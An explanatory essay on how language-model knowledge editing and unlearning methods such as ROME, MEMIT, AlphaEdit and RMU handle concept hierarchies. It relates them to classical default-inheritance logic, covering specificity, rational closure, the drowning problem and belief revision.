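# Do knowledge edits and unlearning propagate correctly through concept hierarchies?

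## What are knowledge edits, unlearning and concept hierarchies?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions of the next word fit a very large body of writing. The model also learns facts in the process. For example, given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it continues with "Paris". Developers often want to change some of this knowledge after training. A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a trained model's weights or prompt (the text it receives as input) that makes the model treat a chosen statement as true. Unlearning is a change meant to remove chosen knowledge or ability while keeping the rest.

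Suppose a developer edits a model so that it says birds no longer fly. The model should now also say that sparrows, which are ordinary birds, do not fly. Its answers about whether penguins and aeroplanes fly should stay the same, and it should still say that sparrows have feathers. The edit itself mentions only birds, so which other answers should change depends on how the concepts are related.

### Concepts, subconcepts and exceptions

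A concept hierarchy orders concepts by the relation "is a kind of". A sparrow is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal, so "sparrow" is a subconcept of "bird", which is a subconcept of "animal". Instances, which are individual things, are at the bottom. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives Victoria University Press as an instance of the concept "publisher". Concepts lower in the hierarchy inherit properties from those above them. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024), a test of edits to categories, uses the example of dogs, which bark and wag their tails. A pitbull is a dog, so it inherits both properties, and they don't have to be learned separately for each breed.

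General statements can be strict rules or defaults. "Penguins are birds" is a strict rule, which has no exceptions. "Birds fly" is a default, which normally holds but has exceptions such as penguins. The difference matters for editing because an exception may survive a change to the default. Suppose an edit says that birds now get around by burrowing instead of flying. Sparrows should then burrow, but ostriches, which already ran instead of flying, should presumably still run. The logic of inheritance covers when an exception survives such a change.

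### How a model holds a fact

Most editing methods are based on a theory of where a model stores facts in its weights. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). Most language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word position separately.

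In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of a model that recall facts. They ran each factual prompt three times through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run, then measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, and the feed-forward parts of the middle layers accounted for most of that effect.

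Meng and colleagues inferred that these feed-forward weights work as a key-value memory. The subject's name produces a key, which is a vector of numbers, and the layer returns a value, another vector that encodes the subject's properties. Concepts at different levels of a hierarchy, such as "bird" and "sparrow", produce different keys, so storing a new value for one is not guaranteed to affect what the model retrieves for the other.

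Developers have several reasons to change or remove this stored knowledge. Facts go out of date, and retraining a large model can cost too much, as Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Powell and colleagues add that developers may want to correct biased or offensive output and delete private information. Another reason is safety. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack before the public can use the model.

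### Ways of editing

Fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer trains the model further on the new statement to make it more probable, often updating only one layer and sometimes limiting how much each weight can change. MEND, a more complex related method, trains a small second network to compute the weight change.

Locate-and-edit methods edit the layers that the key-value theory identifies. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues built to test the theory, changes one fact in one layer. It computes the subject's key k by averaging over several short texts that end in the subject's name, then searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the layer's weight matrix W in a single direction, so that the new matrix W′ satisfies W′k = v while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible. The search for v penalizes changes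 in how the model continues "[subject] is a". Because that phrase prompts the model for the subject's category, ROME is designed to preserve the link between a subject and the concept above it. Each edit also works only one way, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same fact with Seattle's landmark as the subject require two edits.

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, extends the idea to thousands of facts at once. It spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights) and chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error on new and old associations. Nobody can list all the old associations, so MEMIT estimates them from a sample of text and uses a coefficient to set how much they count against the new ones.

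In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to remove that trade-off. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and project the weight change Δ so that ΔK₀ = 0. Since (W + Δ)K₀ then equals WK₀, the layer's output stays the same for every key in the sample. (In practice the equality is approximate, because the method treats directions with very little weight in the sample as empty.) This protects unrelated facts, such as those about aeroplanes, but it also protects facts that should change with the edit. If the key for "sparrow" is in the sample, an edit to "bird" cannot change what the layer returns for sparrows.

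In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt without changing the model's weights. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) defines it as placing an editing text in front of the question so that the answer changes from the old object to the new one. To turn a pitbull into a cat, Powell and colleagues write only "Imagine that a pitbull was a kind of cat" before their question. Retrieval also adds text to the prompt, from documents the system looks up, but it supplements what the model knows, whereas an edit should override it. The change lasts only as long as the editing text stays in the prompt.

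### Ways of unlearning

Most commercial models already refuse dangerous requests, but they still contain the dangerous knowledge, and a cleverly worded prompt, called a jailbreak, can sometimes extract it. The Center for AI Safety, on its page for *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes unlearning as removing the knowledge from the model altogether, though methods may not achieve this. Unlearning methods generally use a forget set of text that represents the knowledge to remove and a retain set that represents the knowledge to keep.

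The oldest approach, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the model's error in predicting the forget set rather than lowering it (*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, 2025). This objective doesn't specify when to stop or what to leave intact, so developers usually add a second term that trains the model normally on the retain set or penalises drift from its original predictions. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) judge the approach unstable and blame it for broad damage.

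Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, works on the model's internal states instead of its output. It draws a random direction u before training and keeps it fixed. On each piece of hazardous text, it pushes the state h of a chosen layer towards c·u, a scaled-up copy of u, by minimising ‖h − c·u‖². Later layers can use little of the resulting state. On harmless text, a second, weighted term keeps the states close to those of the original model. RMU changes only three layers. Li and colleagues concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

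For biology, Li and colleagues' forget set consists of research papers related to the hazardous questions, and their retain set is Wikitext, a general collection drawn from Wikipedia. They had also gathered harmless biology texts to retain, but RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common, because similar material let the model relearn what it had just lost. The training data therefore contain very little that separates hazardous virology from the broader concept of virology.

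Gandikota and colleagues object that random states give the model no definite behaviour to aim for, and that RMU's output on the erased subject can turn incoherent. Their alternative, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the model as its own judge of what counts as expert knowledge. They put two prefixes in front of a text about, say, bioweapons, one attributing it to an expert and one to a novice, and compare the probabilities that the model assigns. The target for training is

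P_erased(text) ∝ P(text) × [P(text | novice) / P(text | expert)]^η

where η sets the strength of the erasure. Words that a novice would be likelier to write gain probability, and words that point to an expert lose it. A small add-on to the early layers learns to match this target, with a retain term to hold other text steady. The boundary of the concept now depends on what the model itself associates with the word "bioweapons", which may or may not be the boundary a biosecurity specialist would draw.

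In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write editing and unlearning as one optimisation problem. The goal is to move the model's answers to a target on one set of questions, keep them fixed on a second set, and keep the overall change small. The target is a new answer for an edit, and a neutral answer for unlearning, as if the model had never learned the fact. The hard part is then deciding which questions go in which set. For example, an edit to "Birds do not fly" must also change the answer to "Do sparrows fly?", but a developer who writes down only the statement about birds has left the sparrow question out of the first set.

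### What the standard tests measure

Researchers usually score edits on three measures, whose names vary between papers. Success, also called efficacy or reliability, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. Generalisation measures whether the model also gives the new answer when the question is reworded. Locality, or specificity, measures whether other answers stay the same. In an example from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball. "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" tests generalisation, and "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" tests locality.

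Applied to the birds, the three scores leave a gap.

| Question after the edit "birds do not fly" | Right answer | Score that checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Do birds fly? | No | Success |
| Are birds capable of flight? | No | Generalisation |
| Do aeroplanes fly? | Yes | Locality |
| Do sparrows fly? | No | None |

A model that has learned only to repeat the edited sentence, in a few wordings, gets the first three rows right. Wang and colleagues observed almost exactly this when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, to replace a concept's definition with that of a related concept. The model scored 100% on success, 76% on paraphrases and 96% on locality, but 0.0 on a measure of whether the concept's instances had changed membership.

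Locality tests can penalise a model for correct answers when they are applied to concepts. In CounterFact, the collection of false facts on which Meng, Bau and colleagues tested ROME, the locality questions concern nearby subjects that share the original answer, and the edited model passes if its answers about them do not change. This is sensible for individual people. But if the same rule were applied to an edit about whether birds fly, sparrows would be chosen as neighbours of "bird" because they also fly, and a model that correctly extended the edit to sparrows would be marked down.

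Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that standard tests miss the further changes an edit implies. If Lionel Messi moves to a new team, the league he plays in may change, and perhaps his country of residence, but the tests check neither. The paper calls these implied changes ripple effects. The term has since widened to include unwanted changes, and *ChainEdit* (2025) treats the two as separate dimensions of the same phenomenon. Specialists in editing now accept much of this criticism. In a progress report on their field, Yao, Chen and colleagues note that AlphaEdit scores 91.13% on paraphrase tests with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but that edited models still often give the old answer when the question comes indirectly, in a story or at the end of a chain of reasoning.

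Unlearning is similarly measured by two scores. Accuracy on the forgotten subject should fall to the level of guessing, and accuracy on general knowledge should not fall. The average score for general knowledge can hide losses in individual subjects. After RMU, the average barely changed, but the scores for introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply.

A change can therefore go wrong in two ways. Under-propagation occurs when a change doesn't reach knowledge that should change with it, as when birds no longer fly in a model's answers but sparrows still do. Over-propagation occurs when a change spreads to knowledge that should have stayed the same, as when the same edit also alters the model's answers about whether aeroplanes fly or sparrows have feathers. Luo and colleagues call these "under-spread" and "over-spread". An edit that avoids one can still cause the other, and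 a single edit can cause both. Meng, Bau and colleagues used MEND to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. In response to one prompt, the edited model still described Curie as collaborating with the physicist Henri Becquerel, and in response to another it gave medicine as the field of the physicist Robert Millikan, whom the edit had not mentioned.

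## What should a subconcept inherit, and when does an exception win?

An edit to "birds fly" should change a model's answers about sparrows, but perhaps not about penguins. To judge such an edit, we first need to know which answers were right before it, given a fixed set of general statements and their exceptions. Artificial intelligence researchers worked on this problem in the 1980s. They stored knowledge in inheritance networks, diagrams with a node for each class or individual and links from narrower classes to broader ones. A program called a reasoner followed the links to answer questions. The early reasoners were fast, but often nobody had defined which conclusions they should reach, and Etherington saw little use in speed without such a definition (*More On Inheritance Hierarchies with Exceptions*, 1987).

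Etherington took an example from earlier work by Fahlman and colleagues:

- Molluscs normally have shells.
- Cephalopods are molluscs, but they normally have no shell.
- Nautili are cephalopods, and they do have shells.
- Fred is a nautilus.

Most people who read this list will agree that Fred has a shell and that a squid, which is a cephalopod but not a nautilus, has none, but it is harder to state a rule that gives both answers. Fred is a nautilus, a cephalopod and a mollusc, and the general statements about these classes conflict on shells. In Etherington's network, every link between two classes means "normally", so the only certain statement is that Fred is a nautilus.

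### Why plain defaults conflict

Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, gives general statements of this kind an exact form. A default is a rule written

(γ : θ) / τ

where γ is the prerequisite, θ the justification and τ the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains the notation this way: someone who knows γ, and has no evidence that θ is false, may infer τ. In a "normal" default the justification and the conclusion are the same. The statements about classes then become five normal defaults, in which ¬ means "not":

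- mollusc(x) : shell(x) / shell(x)
- cephalopod(x) : mollusc(x) / mollusc(x)
- cephalopod(x) : ¬shell(x) / ¬shell(x)
- nautilus(x) : cephalopod(x) / cephalopod(x)
- nautilus(x) : shell(x) / shell(x)

The first line means that if x is a mollusc and nothing rules out its having a shell, we may infer that it has one.

The conclusion of one default can contradict the justification of another, so applying them in a different order could change the result. Reiter solved this by defining a whole set of conclusions at once, which he called an extension. The test for whether a set E is an extension starts from the known facts. It adds whatever follows by ordinary logic, then the conclusion of each default whose prerequisite is already there and whose justification does not contradict E. These steps repeat until nothing new appears, and E is an extension if the result is E itself. The definition is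 circular because E appears in its own test, so in practice one has to guess a set and then check it.

For Fred, two guesses pass, and both make Fred a nautilus, a cephalopod and a mollusc. The first also includes a shell. This contradicts the justification of the cephalopod default, so that default doesn't apply, and the nautilus default supplies the shell. The second includes "no shell", which contradicts the justifications of the nautilus and mollusc defaults, and the cephalopod default supplies "no shell". Both guesses are consistent and apply their defaults properly, so plain default logic doesn't favour the one with the shell. A squid has the same two possibilities.

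One repair is to write the exceptions into the rules. Logic programming takes a related approach, in which a rule might be that a bird flies unless it can be proved to be a penguin. The mollusc rule would similarly exclude cephalopods, and the cephalopod rule would exclude nautili. This gives the right answers, but whoever writes the mollusc rule has to know every exceptional class below it and rewrite the rule whenever a new one turns up. Someone who edits a model to output "birds do not fly" doesn't supply a list of exceptions.

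Another repair keeps the defaults unchanged and ranks them by priority. When two defaults conflict, only the extension that applies the stronger one remains. If the nautilus default outranks the cephalopod default, Fred has a shell. Someone still has to supply the ranking, but the links in a concept hierarchy already contain most of it.

### Narrower classes override broader ones

In the mid-1980s David Touretzky proposed deriving the order from the network using specificity, the principle that information about a narrower class overrides information about a broader one. He measured specificity by inferential distance. As Boutilier's *A Semantical Approach to Stable Inheritance Reasoning* (1989) defines it, class B is closer to A than class C is if there is a path from A to C through B. If A could inherit conflicting properties from B and C, it takes the property from the closer one.

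Etherington states the same idea as a simplified procedure. Suppose x could inherit a property P because it is a B, and not-P because it is a C.

1. If C is a kind of B, but B is not a kind of C, x inherits not-P.
2. If B is a kind of C, but C is not a kind of B, x inherits P.
3. Otherwise x inherits neither.

For Fred, P is having a shell, B is nautilus and C is cephalopod. Nautili are a kind of cephalopod, so Fred has a shell. For the squid, the conflict is between mollusc and cephalopod. Cephalopods are a kind of mollusc, so the squid has no shell.

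The conclusion that Fred has a shell follows from the statement that nautili have shells. The statement that molluscs have shells supports the same conclusion, but the statement that cephalopods have none overrides it. Without the statement about nautili, the right conclusion would be that Fred has no shell. A concept can therefore share a property with a more general concept without inheriting it, which matters when someone changes the general statement.

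Many early reasoners measured distance by counting links and took the property from the class fewest links away, which can give the wrong answer after someone adds true facts to the network. Counting works in the original network, where Fred is two links from "shell" (through nautilus) and three from "no shell" (through nautilus and cephalopod). But suppose someone files Fred under a new class for one species, the chambered nautilus, and also records directly that Fred is a cephalopod. The route to "shell" now has three links (Fred, chambered nautilus, nautilus, shell) and the route to "no shell" has two (Fred, cephalopod, no shell), so a reasoner that counts links concludes that Fred has no shell. Inferential distance still gives the right answer because a path from Fred to cephalopod still passes through nautilus.

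Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, in *A Clash of Intuitions* (1987), illustrate the problem with settling conflicts by counting links. Elephants are grey, royal elephants are not, and Clyde is a royal elephant. If someone adds the true but redundant statement that Clyde is an elephant, the route from Clyde to "grey" through "elephant" is as long as the route to "not grey" through "royal elephant", so counting can't decide between them. The number of links depends on how finely someone divided the hierarchy and which obvious facts they wrote down, neither of which should affect Clyde's colour.

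Etherington proved that the facts about individuals that Touretzky's procedure returns always belong to a single extension of the corresponding default theory, leaving aside a special kind of link that only blocks conclusions. The procedure therefore never combines beliefs from incompatible extensions. It also needs far less computation than general default logic, where no program can confirm every conclusion, however long it runs, because checking consistency is not always computable. Touretzky's procedure first adds redundant links to the network, at worst a number that grows with the square of the network's size, and can then answer questions in linear time. It has to repeat this preparation after every change to the network.

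Boutilier found a hidden assumption in inferential distance. Suppose that people who work hard are normally productive, and that researchers normally work hard but are normally not productive. Sarah is a researcher and works hard. Inferential distance implies that she is unproductive, since researchers are a kind of hard worker. But if Sarah works hard for a separate reason, such as an editorial job, and gets a lot done because of it, her being a researcher is no reason to ignore the rule that hard workers are normally productive. Boutilier concludes that inferential distance is justified only if we assume that Sarah works hard *because* she is a researcher, and considers that assumption reasonable when there is no other information.

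### When neither class is narrower

Specificity can't settle a conflict between two classes when neither is a subclass of the other. In the standard example, the Nixon diamond, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both. Etherington's procedure reaches its third step and gives no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. The corresponding default theory has two extensions, one for each answer.

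According to Touretzky and colleagues, reasoners that count links either choose an answer arbitrarily or report that Nixon both is and is not a pacifist. A sound reasoner must instead detect the ambiguity, and it can then be credulous or skeptical. A credulous reasoner, as in Touretzky's original theory, builds two separate extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. A skeptical reasoner, as in Horty, Thomason and Touretzky's *A Skeptical Theory of Inheritance in Nonmonotonic Semantic Networks* (1987), draws no conclusion about whether he is a pacifist.

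According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, credulous reasoning gives the conclusions a rational person may believe, and skeptical reasoning gives those a rational person must believe. Credulous reasoning is useful for surveying the options before a practical choice, when other considerations will narrow them down. Skeptical reasoning suits someone who wants to add only uncontested conclusions to a store of knowledge.

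Touretzky and colleagues show that the 1987 skeptical theory of Horty and colleagues can yield conclusions that do not hold in every credulous extension. Suppose that pacifists are normally anti-military, that football fans are normally not, and that Nixon is a football fan. In the extension where Nixon is a pacifist, his view of the military is open to dispute. But the 1987 theory does not include the conclusion that Nixon is a pacifist, so it has no argument that he is anti-military, and it implies that he is not because he is a football fan. A more cautious skeptic would leave both questions open, because Nixon could be a pacifist and so could be anti-military.

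The opposite problem arises when conflicting arguments support the same conclusion. Suppose Quakers tend to be doves, Republicans tend to be hawks, and both doves and hawks tend to be political. Then Nixon is political in either extension, although the two arguments for this contradict each other. Logicians call this a floating conclusion. According to the Encyclopedia, Horty thinks one should draw such conclusions when they are valuable and mistakes do little harm, and avoid them as mistakes become more harmful.

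### Rational closure and the drowning problem

Inferential distance works on diagrams. In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992), Lehmann and Magidor wanted a purely logical account for any set of statements of the form "if α, then normally β", written α |~ β. Their account, called rational closure, ranks descriptions by how exceptional they are, with rank 0 the most normal.

The molluscs show how the ranking works. For now, we treat "cephalopods are molluscs" and "nautili are cephalopods" as strict rules, and only the three statements about shells as defaults. We first read all three defaults as if they had no exceptions. A snail can satisfy them, so "mollusc" has rank 0. A cephalopod can't, because it would need a shell as a mollusc and would have to lack one as a cephalopod. We then discard the default about molluscs and test the other two. A squid can satisfy both, so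 "cephalopod" has rank 1. A nautilus still can't, because the defaults about cephalopods and nautili conflict. Once we discard the cephalopod default too, a nautilus can satisfy the one that remains, so "nautilus" has rank 2.

A lower rank means a more normal case, so members of a class normally have a shell if "member with a shell" has a lower rank than "member without a shell".

| Class | Rank with a shell | Rank without a shell | Conclusion |
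|---|---|---|---|
| Mollusc | 0 | 1 | Normally has a shell |
| Cephalopod | 2 | 1 | Normally has none |
| Nautilus | 2 | 3 | Normally has a shell |

Rational closure gives the same answers as inferential distance, without any rule about paths. It also handles irrelevant details sensibly. In Lehmann and Magidor's examples, green birds fly because nothing suggests that green birds are unusual, and black penguins don't fly because they are normal penguins. For Nixon, "pacifist" and "not a pacifist" have the same rank, so neither follows. The method also needs fairly little computation, with at most about n² checks of whether a description is exceptional for n statements.

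Rational closure has a weakness when a class has more than one property to inherit. Molluscs, including cephalopods, normally have a mantle, a fold of tissue that covers the body. If we add "molluscs normally have a mantle" to the list, cephalopods are still at rank 1, where the procedure has already discarded every default about molluscs, including this one. A cephalopod with a mantle and a cephalopod without one are both at rank 1, so rational closure gives no answer about whether cephalopods normally have one. Cephalopods are exceptional only in lacking a shell, but they inherit none of the other properties that molluscs normally have.

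This is the drowning problem, which Benferhat and colleagues named in 1993. In the usual example, because penguins don't fly, rational closure doesn't conclude that they have wings, but it doesn't conclude that they lack them either. If someone used rational closure to grade an edited language model, a model that could no longer say whether penguins have wings would not be marked wrong.

Lehmann and Magidor knew about this and defended it. Suppose most Swedes are tall and blond, and we are about to meet Jon, a short Swede. Under rational closure, we can't conclude whether Jon is blond, because short Swedes are exceptional. Lehmann and Magidor argue that this is the safer policy in a system that can only store positive statements of the form "if α, then normally β". If most short Swedes turn out to be blond, someone can add that. But if the system had assumed that they were blond, and only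 half of them were, no statement could correct it, because "short Swedes are normally not blond" would also be false.

The argument is sound for a system with that restriction. Accepting it for a concept hierarchy, however, would mean restating all the ordinary properties that each exceptional class keeps, which is the work inheritance was meant to save. Lehmann and Magidor themselves treated rational closure as a minimum, holding that a reasonable system should draw all of its conclusions and might draw more. They left open the search for a natural system with more inheritance.

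Lehmann proposed lexicographic closure in 1995. It ranks possible cases by the defaults they violate, considering first how specific those defaults are and then how many are violated. A cephalopod with a mantle but no shell violates only the default that molluscs have shells, while one with neither also violates the default that molluscs have mantles. The first case is therefore more normal, so cephalopods inherit the mantle default.

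Counting violations ignores connections between properties. The Encyclopedia cites Koons's proposal that causal connections should decide which properties an exceptional class loses. If birds have strong forelimb muscles because they fly, learning that penguins don't fly is a reason to doubt that they have such muscles, but not to doubt unconnected properties. (Real penguins do have strong forelimb muscles, which they use to swim, so the example only illustrates the form of the argument.) On this view, the hierarchy alone doesn't determine which properties an exception keeps, because that also depends on why members of the class have their properties.

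### Can every property be cancelled?

In Etherington's version of the mollusc network, "cephalopods are molluscs" is a default, just like "molluscs have shells". Touretzky's scheme had no strict links between classes. Brachman (1985), in *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, objected to the fashion for describing concepts entirely by typical properties that particular cases could cancel. Cancellation makes it easy to represent a three-legged elephant, but Brachman argued that it makes composite descriptions impossible, those whose meaning depends on their parts and how the parts fit together.

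"Cephalopod with a shell" is a description of this kind. By definition, anything that fits it is a cephalopod and has a shell, and vice versa. If every property is a default, neither inference is guaranteed. One exception could cancel the shell of something classed as a "cephalopod with a shell", and another could cancel its being a cephalopod. The phrase would then be a label for some typical properties instead of a definition.

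The usual reply accepts the objection and keeps strict rules and defaults apart. Horty and Thomason (1988) published a paper on combining the two, *Mixing Strict and Defeasible Inheritance*. The Encyclopedia now draws its networks with double arrows for strict rules and single arrows for defaults. Lehmann and Magidor express a strict rule by stating that its violation leads to a contradiction, for example

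cephalopod ∧ ¬mollusc |~ false

where ∧ means "and". The ranking procedure never discards a statement of this form, however exceptional the class.

The mollusc example shows why this is needed. If membership is a default, as in Etherington's network, the ranks and the conclusions about shells stay the same, but the drowning problem also affects the hierarchy. By rank 2, the first rank where nautili fit, the procedure has discarded "cephalopods are molluscs" along with the other statements about cephalopods. Rational closure then can't conclude that nautili are molluscs.

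The distinction also bears on Boutilier's worry about Sarah. If every researcher worked hard, the statement that Sarah works hard would add no information and no separate reason. It does add information because only most researchers work hard. Logicians therefore distinguish strong specificity, where the narrower class falls under the broader one strictly, from weak specificity, where it does so only normally. The case for letting the narrower class win is clearest when specificity is strong, as in "penguins are birds" and "nautili are cephalopods".

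The order of strict and default steps in an argument can matter. Ford observed in 2004 that if most As are Bs, and all Bs are Ds, then at least some As must be Ds (provided there are any As). But if all As are Cs, and most Cs are not Ds, every A may still be a D. For example, all nautili are cephalopods and most cephalopods have no shell, but every nautilus has one.

### Where the theories agree and where intuitions clash

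By 1987 there were several well-founded theories of inheritance, which Touretzky and colleagues compared in *A Clash of Intuitions*. All of them let subclasses override the classes above them, still give the right answer when a redundant statement about Clyde or Fred is added, and treat Nixon's case as ambiguous. They give different results for more complicated networks, and the paper suggests that there may be no single best theory.

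Researchers disagree about when a narrower class overrides a broader one. Suppose Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant, and neither class contains the other. African elephants are grey only because elephants in general are, and royal elephants are not grey. Under Touretzky's rule, Clyde's colour is ambiguous. Erik Sandewall thought it obvious that Clyde is not grey, because "royal elephant" overrides "elephant" and African elephants have no separate reason to be grey.

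Touretzky and colleagues answered with a network of the same shape. Men normally drink beer, and marines and chaplains are normally men, but chaplains normally don't drink beer. George is a marine chaplain. By Sandewall's rule George doesn't drink beer, but this seems much less certain than Clyde's colour, because it depends on how much marines drink, which the network doesn't include. If two networks have the same links but different correct answers, no rule that uses only the links can get both right.

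Under Sandewall's rule, adding a statement that the network already implies can also remove another conclusion. For example, the rule implies that African elephants are grey. If someone records this as a separate statement, their greyness no longer comes only from elephants in general, so "African elephant" and "royal elephant" conflict directly and Clyde's colour becomes ambiguous. Boutilier argues that adding a consequence of a network to the network should leave all its other consequences unchanged. Reasoners based on inferential distance, including Touretzky's own, fail that test.

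Theories also differ on whether a class must agree with the class above it. Suppose the members of a club are normally both Quakers and Republicans, so that their pacifism is ambiguous, and suppose the club's founders are members but not Republicans. One approach passes properties down the hierarchy one level at a time. It reaches no conclusion about whether the members are pacifists, so the founders have none to inherit. Another approach builds arguments from the bottom up and concludes that the founders are pacifists, because they are Quakers and the Republican argument doesn't apply to them. The first approach guarantees that a subclass agrees with its superclass unless someone has stated an exception, while the second can reach a reasonable conclusion about the subclass even when the superclass remains in doubt.

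Logicians also disagree about when it is desirable to reason backwards from a default. Rational closure infers from "birds normally fly" that something that doesn't fly is normally not a bird, while the normal defaults in the mollusc example work in one direction only. The choice affects whether an edit to what birds do should also change which animals count as birds.

Touretzky, Thomason and Horty, in *A Skeptic's Menagerie* (1991), found that subtle differences in how a theory builds its arguments can lead to very different conclusions. This limits which questions in a language model test have a single right answer. Questions about Fred and the squid belong on the test because each lies on a single chain of classes and the theories agree about them. Questions about a cephalopod's mantle and a penguin's wings also belong, provided the test writer does not follow rational closure, which draws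 no conclusion about either. A question about Nixon should accept "it is unclear" as an answer, and a question about George would need to include how much marines drink.

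## What should change when a general fact is edited or deleted?

The right answers about Fred and the squid came from a fixed list of general statements, and an edit changes that list. The simplest standard is that an edited model's answers should follow from the new list by the same inheritance rules.

The table shows five changes to the mollusc example, each made separately to the original list. It treats memberships such as "cephalopods are molluscs" as strict rules. The snail represents any mollusc without its own exception, and "no answer" means that the list does not determine the answer.

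| Change to the list | Snail | Squid | Nautilus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shell | No shell | Shell |
| Reverse the top default: "molluscs normally have no shell" | No shell | No shell | Shell |
| Delete "molluscs normally have shells" | No answer | No shell | Shell |
| Add "molluscs normally have a mantle" | Shell, mantle | No shell, mantle | Shell, mantle |
| Delete "cephalopods normally have no shell" | Shell | Shell | Shell |
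| Reclassify one species of squid as a snail | Shell | Shell for that species, none for other squids | Shell |

Reversing the top default changes only the answer about the snail. The nautilus keeps its shell because the statement about nautili is more specific. The squid still has no shell, but now for two reasons instead of one. A correct edit near the top of a hierarchy can leave many of the concepts below it unchanged, and a test that scored edits by the number of subconcepts changed would give this one a low score.

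Every mollusc, including the squid, inherits the mantle default because having a mantle has nothing to do with the squid's missing shell. Because of the drowning problem, rational closure wouldn't settle whether squids have a mantle, so the table departs from it here. By Koons's test of causal connection, squids shouldn't inherit a new default such as "molluscs normally have a muscle that pulls them into their shell".

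The reclassified species would lose the traits it inherited as a cephalopod and gain a shell, like an ordinary mollusc. It would keep its mantle, because squids and snails both inherit that trait from "mollusc".

### Deleting an exception brings the default back

Deleting a default leaves a question unanswered only if no more general statement in the list answers it. After someone deletes "cephalopods normally have no shell", the list implies that squids have shells, because squids are molluscs and molluscs normally have shells. The third row gives no answer for the snail only because the list contains nothing more general than the deleted default.

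Luo and colleagues' target for unlearning has two parts: the model should give a neutral answer, and it should answer as if it had never learned the fact. These goals conflict when the fact is an exception. Someone who knew that birds fly, and had never heard that penguins don't, would say that penguins fly. A developer who deletes only the exception should therefore expect a confident and false answer. To get a neutral one, the developer also has to add what logicians call a defeater, a statement that blocks the inference that penguins fly without asserting that they don't.

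### Why the reasons for a belief matter

The table assumes that the snail inherits its shell, since the list includes no separate statement that snails have one. If a zoologist had also recorded seeing the shell, that answer should stay the same after the default is deleted. Likewise, if someone had dissected the reclassified squid and found no shell, moving it to another group should not change the answer. *A Conditional Perspective for Iterated Belief Contraction* (2019) represents such beliefs as [β | α], meaning "belief β even in the absence of α". A person accepts [can't fly | penguin] about an animal if they would still believe it can't fly after giving up the belief that it is a penguin.

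A list of someone's beliefs doesn't show which ones would survive if one of them were given up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers Smith's vote from his beliefs that the party will support the subsidy and that she will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Both then learn that the party won't support it. Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, while Bob now expects her not to, and neither has made a mistake. Two language models could similarly give identical answers before an edit and rightly give different ones after it.

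Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979 and preferred to call reason maintenance systems, are programs that keep the record this requires. According to Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, one should keep a belief for as long as an independent justification remains, and abandon it when the last one goes. The program stores each reason in the form (I, O, c). The conclusion c holds if the program accepts everything in the list I and nothing in the list O. For a snail called Sam, the mollusc default becomes

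({Sam is a mollusc}, {Sam is an exception}, Sam has a shell)

If someone has seen Sam's shell, the program stores a second reason for the same conclusion, with both lists empty. Deleting the default removes the first reason, so the program keeps the conclusion that Sam has a shell only if the second reason exists. The program also requires every chain of reasons to start from something outside the chain. Otherwise, "molluscs have shells" and "snails have shells" could support each other, and neither would ever be removed.

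Some philosophers think a belief can be kept without a record of the reasons for it, as long as it fits with the other beliefs. Peter Gärdenfors argued that storing reasons takes too much computation, that people rarely remember their reasons anyway, and that ranking beliefs by importance could serve the same purpose. Doyle replied that a ranking detailed enough to recover the reasons would take at least as much work to keep up to date. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later showed that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent. Both require storing something besides the beliefs themselves, either the reasons or a ranking.

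A language model doesn't come with a readable record of this kind, so some apparent failures are hard to judge. Its training text probably contains many statements that snails have shells, apart from any about molluscs. If an edit to "mollusc" leaves the answer about snails unchanged, the edit may have under-propagated, or the model may have independent support for the answer. An unfamiliar species, whose shell the model can only infer, makes a cleaner test.

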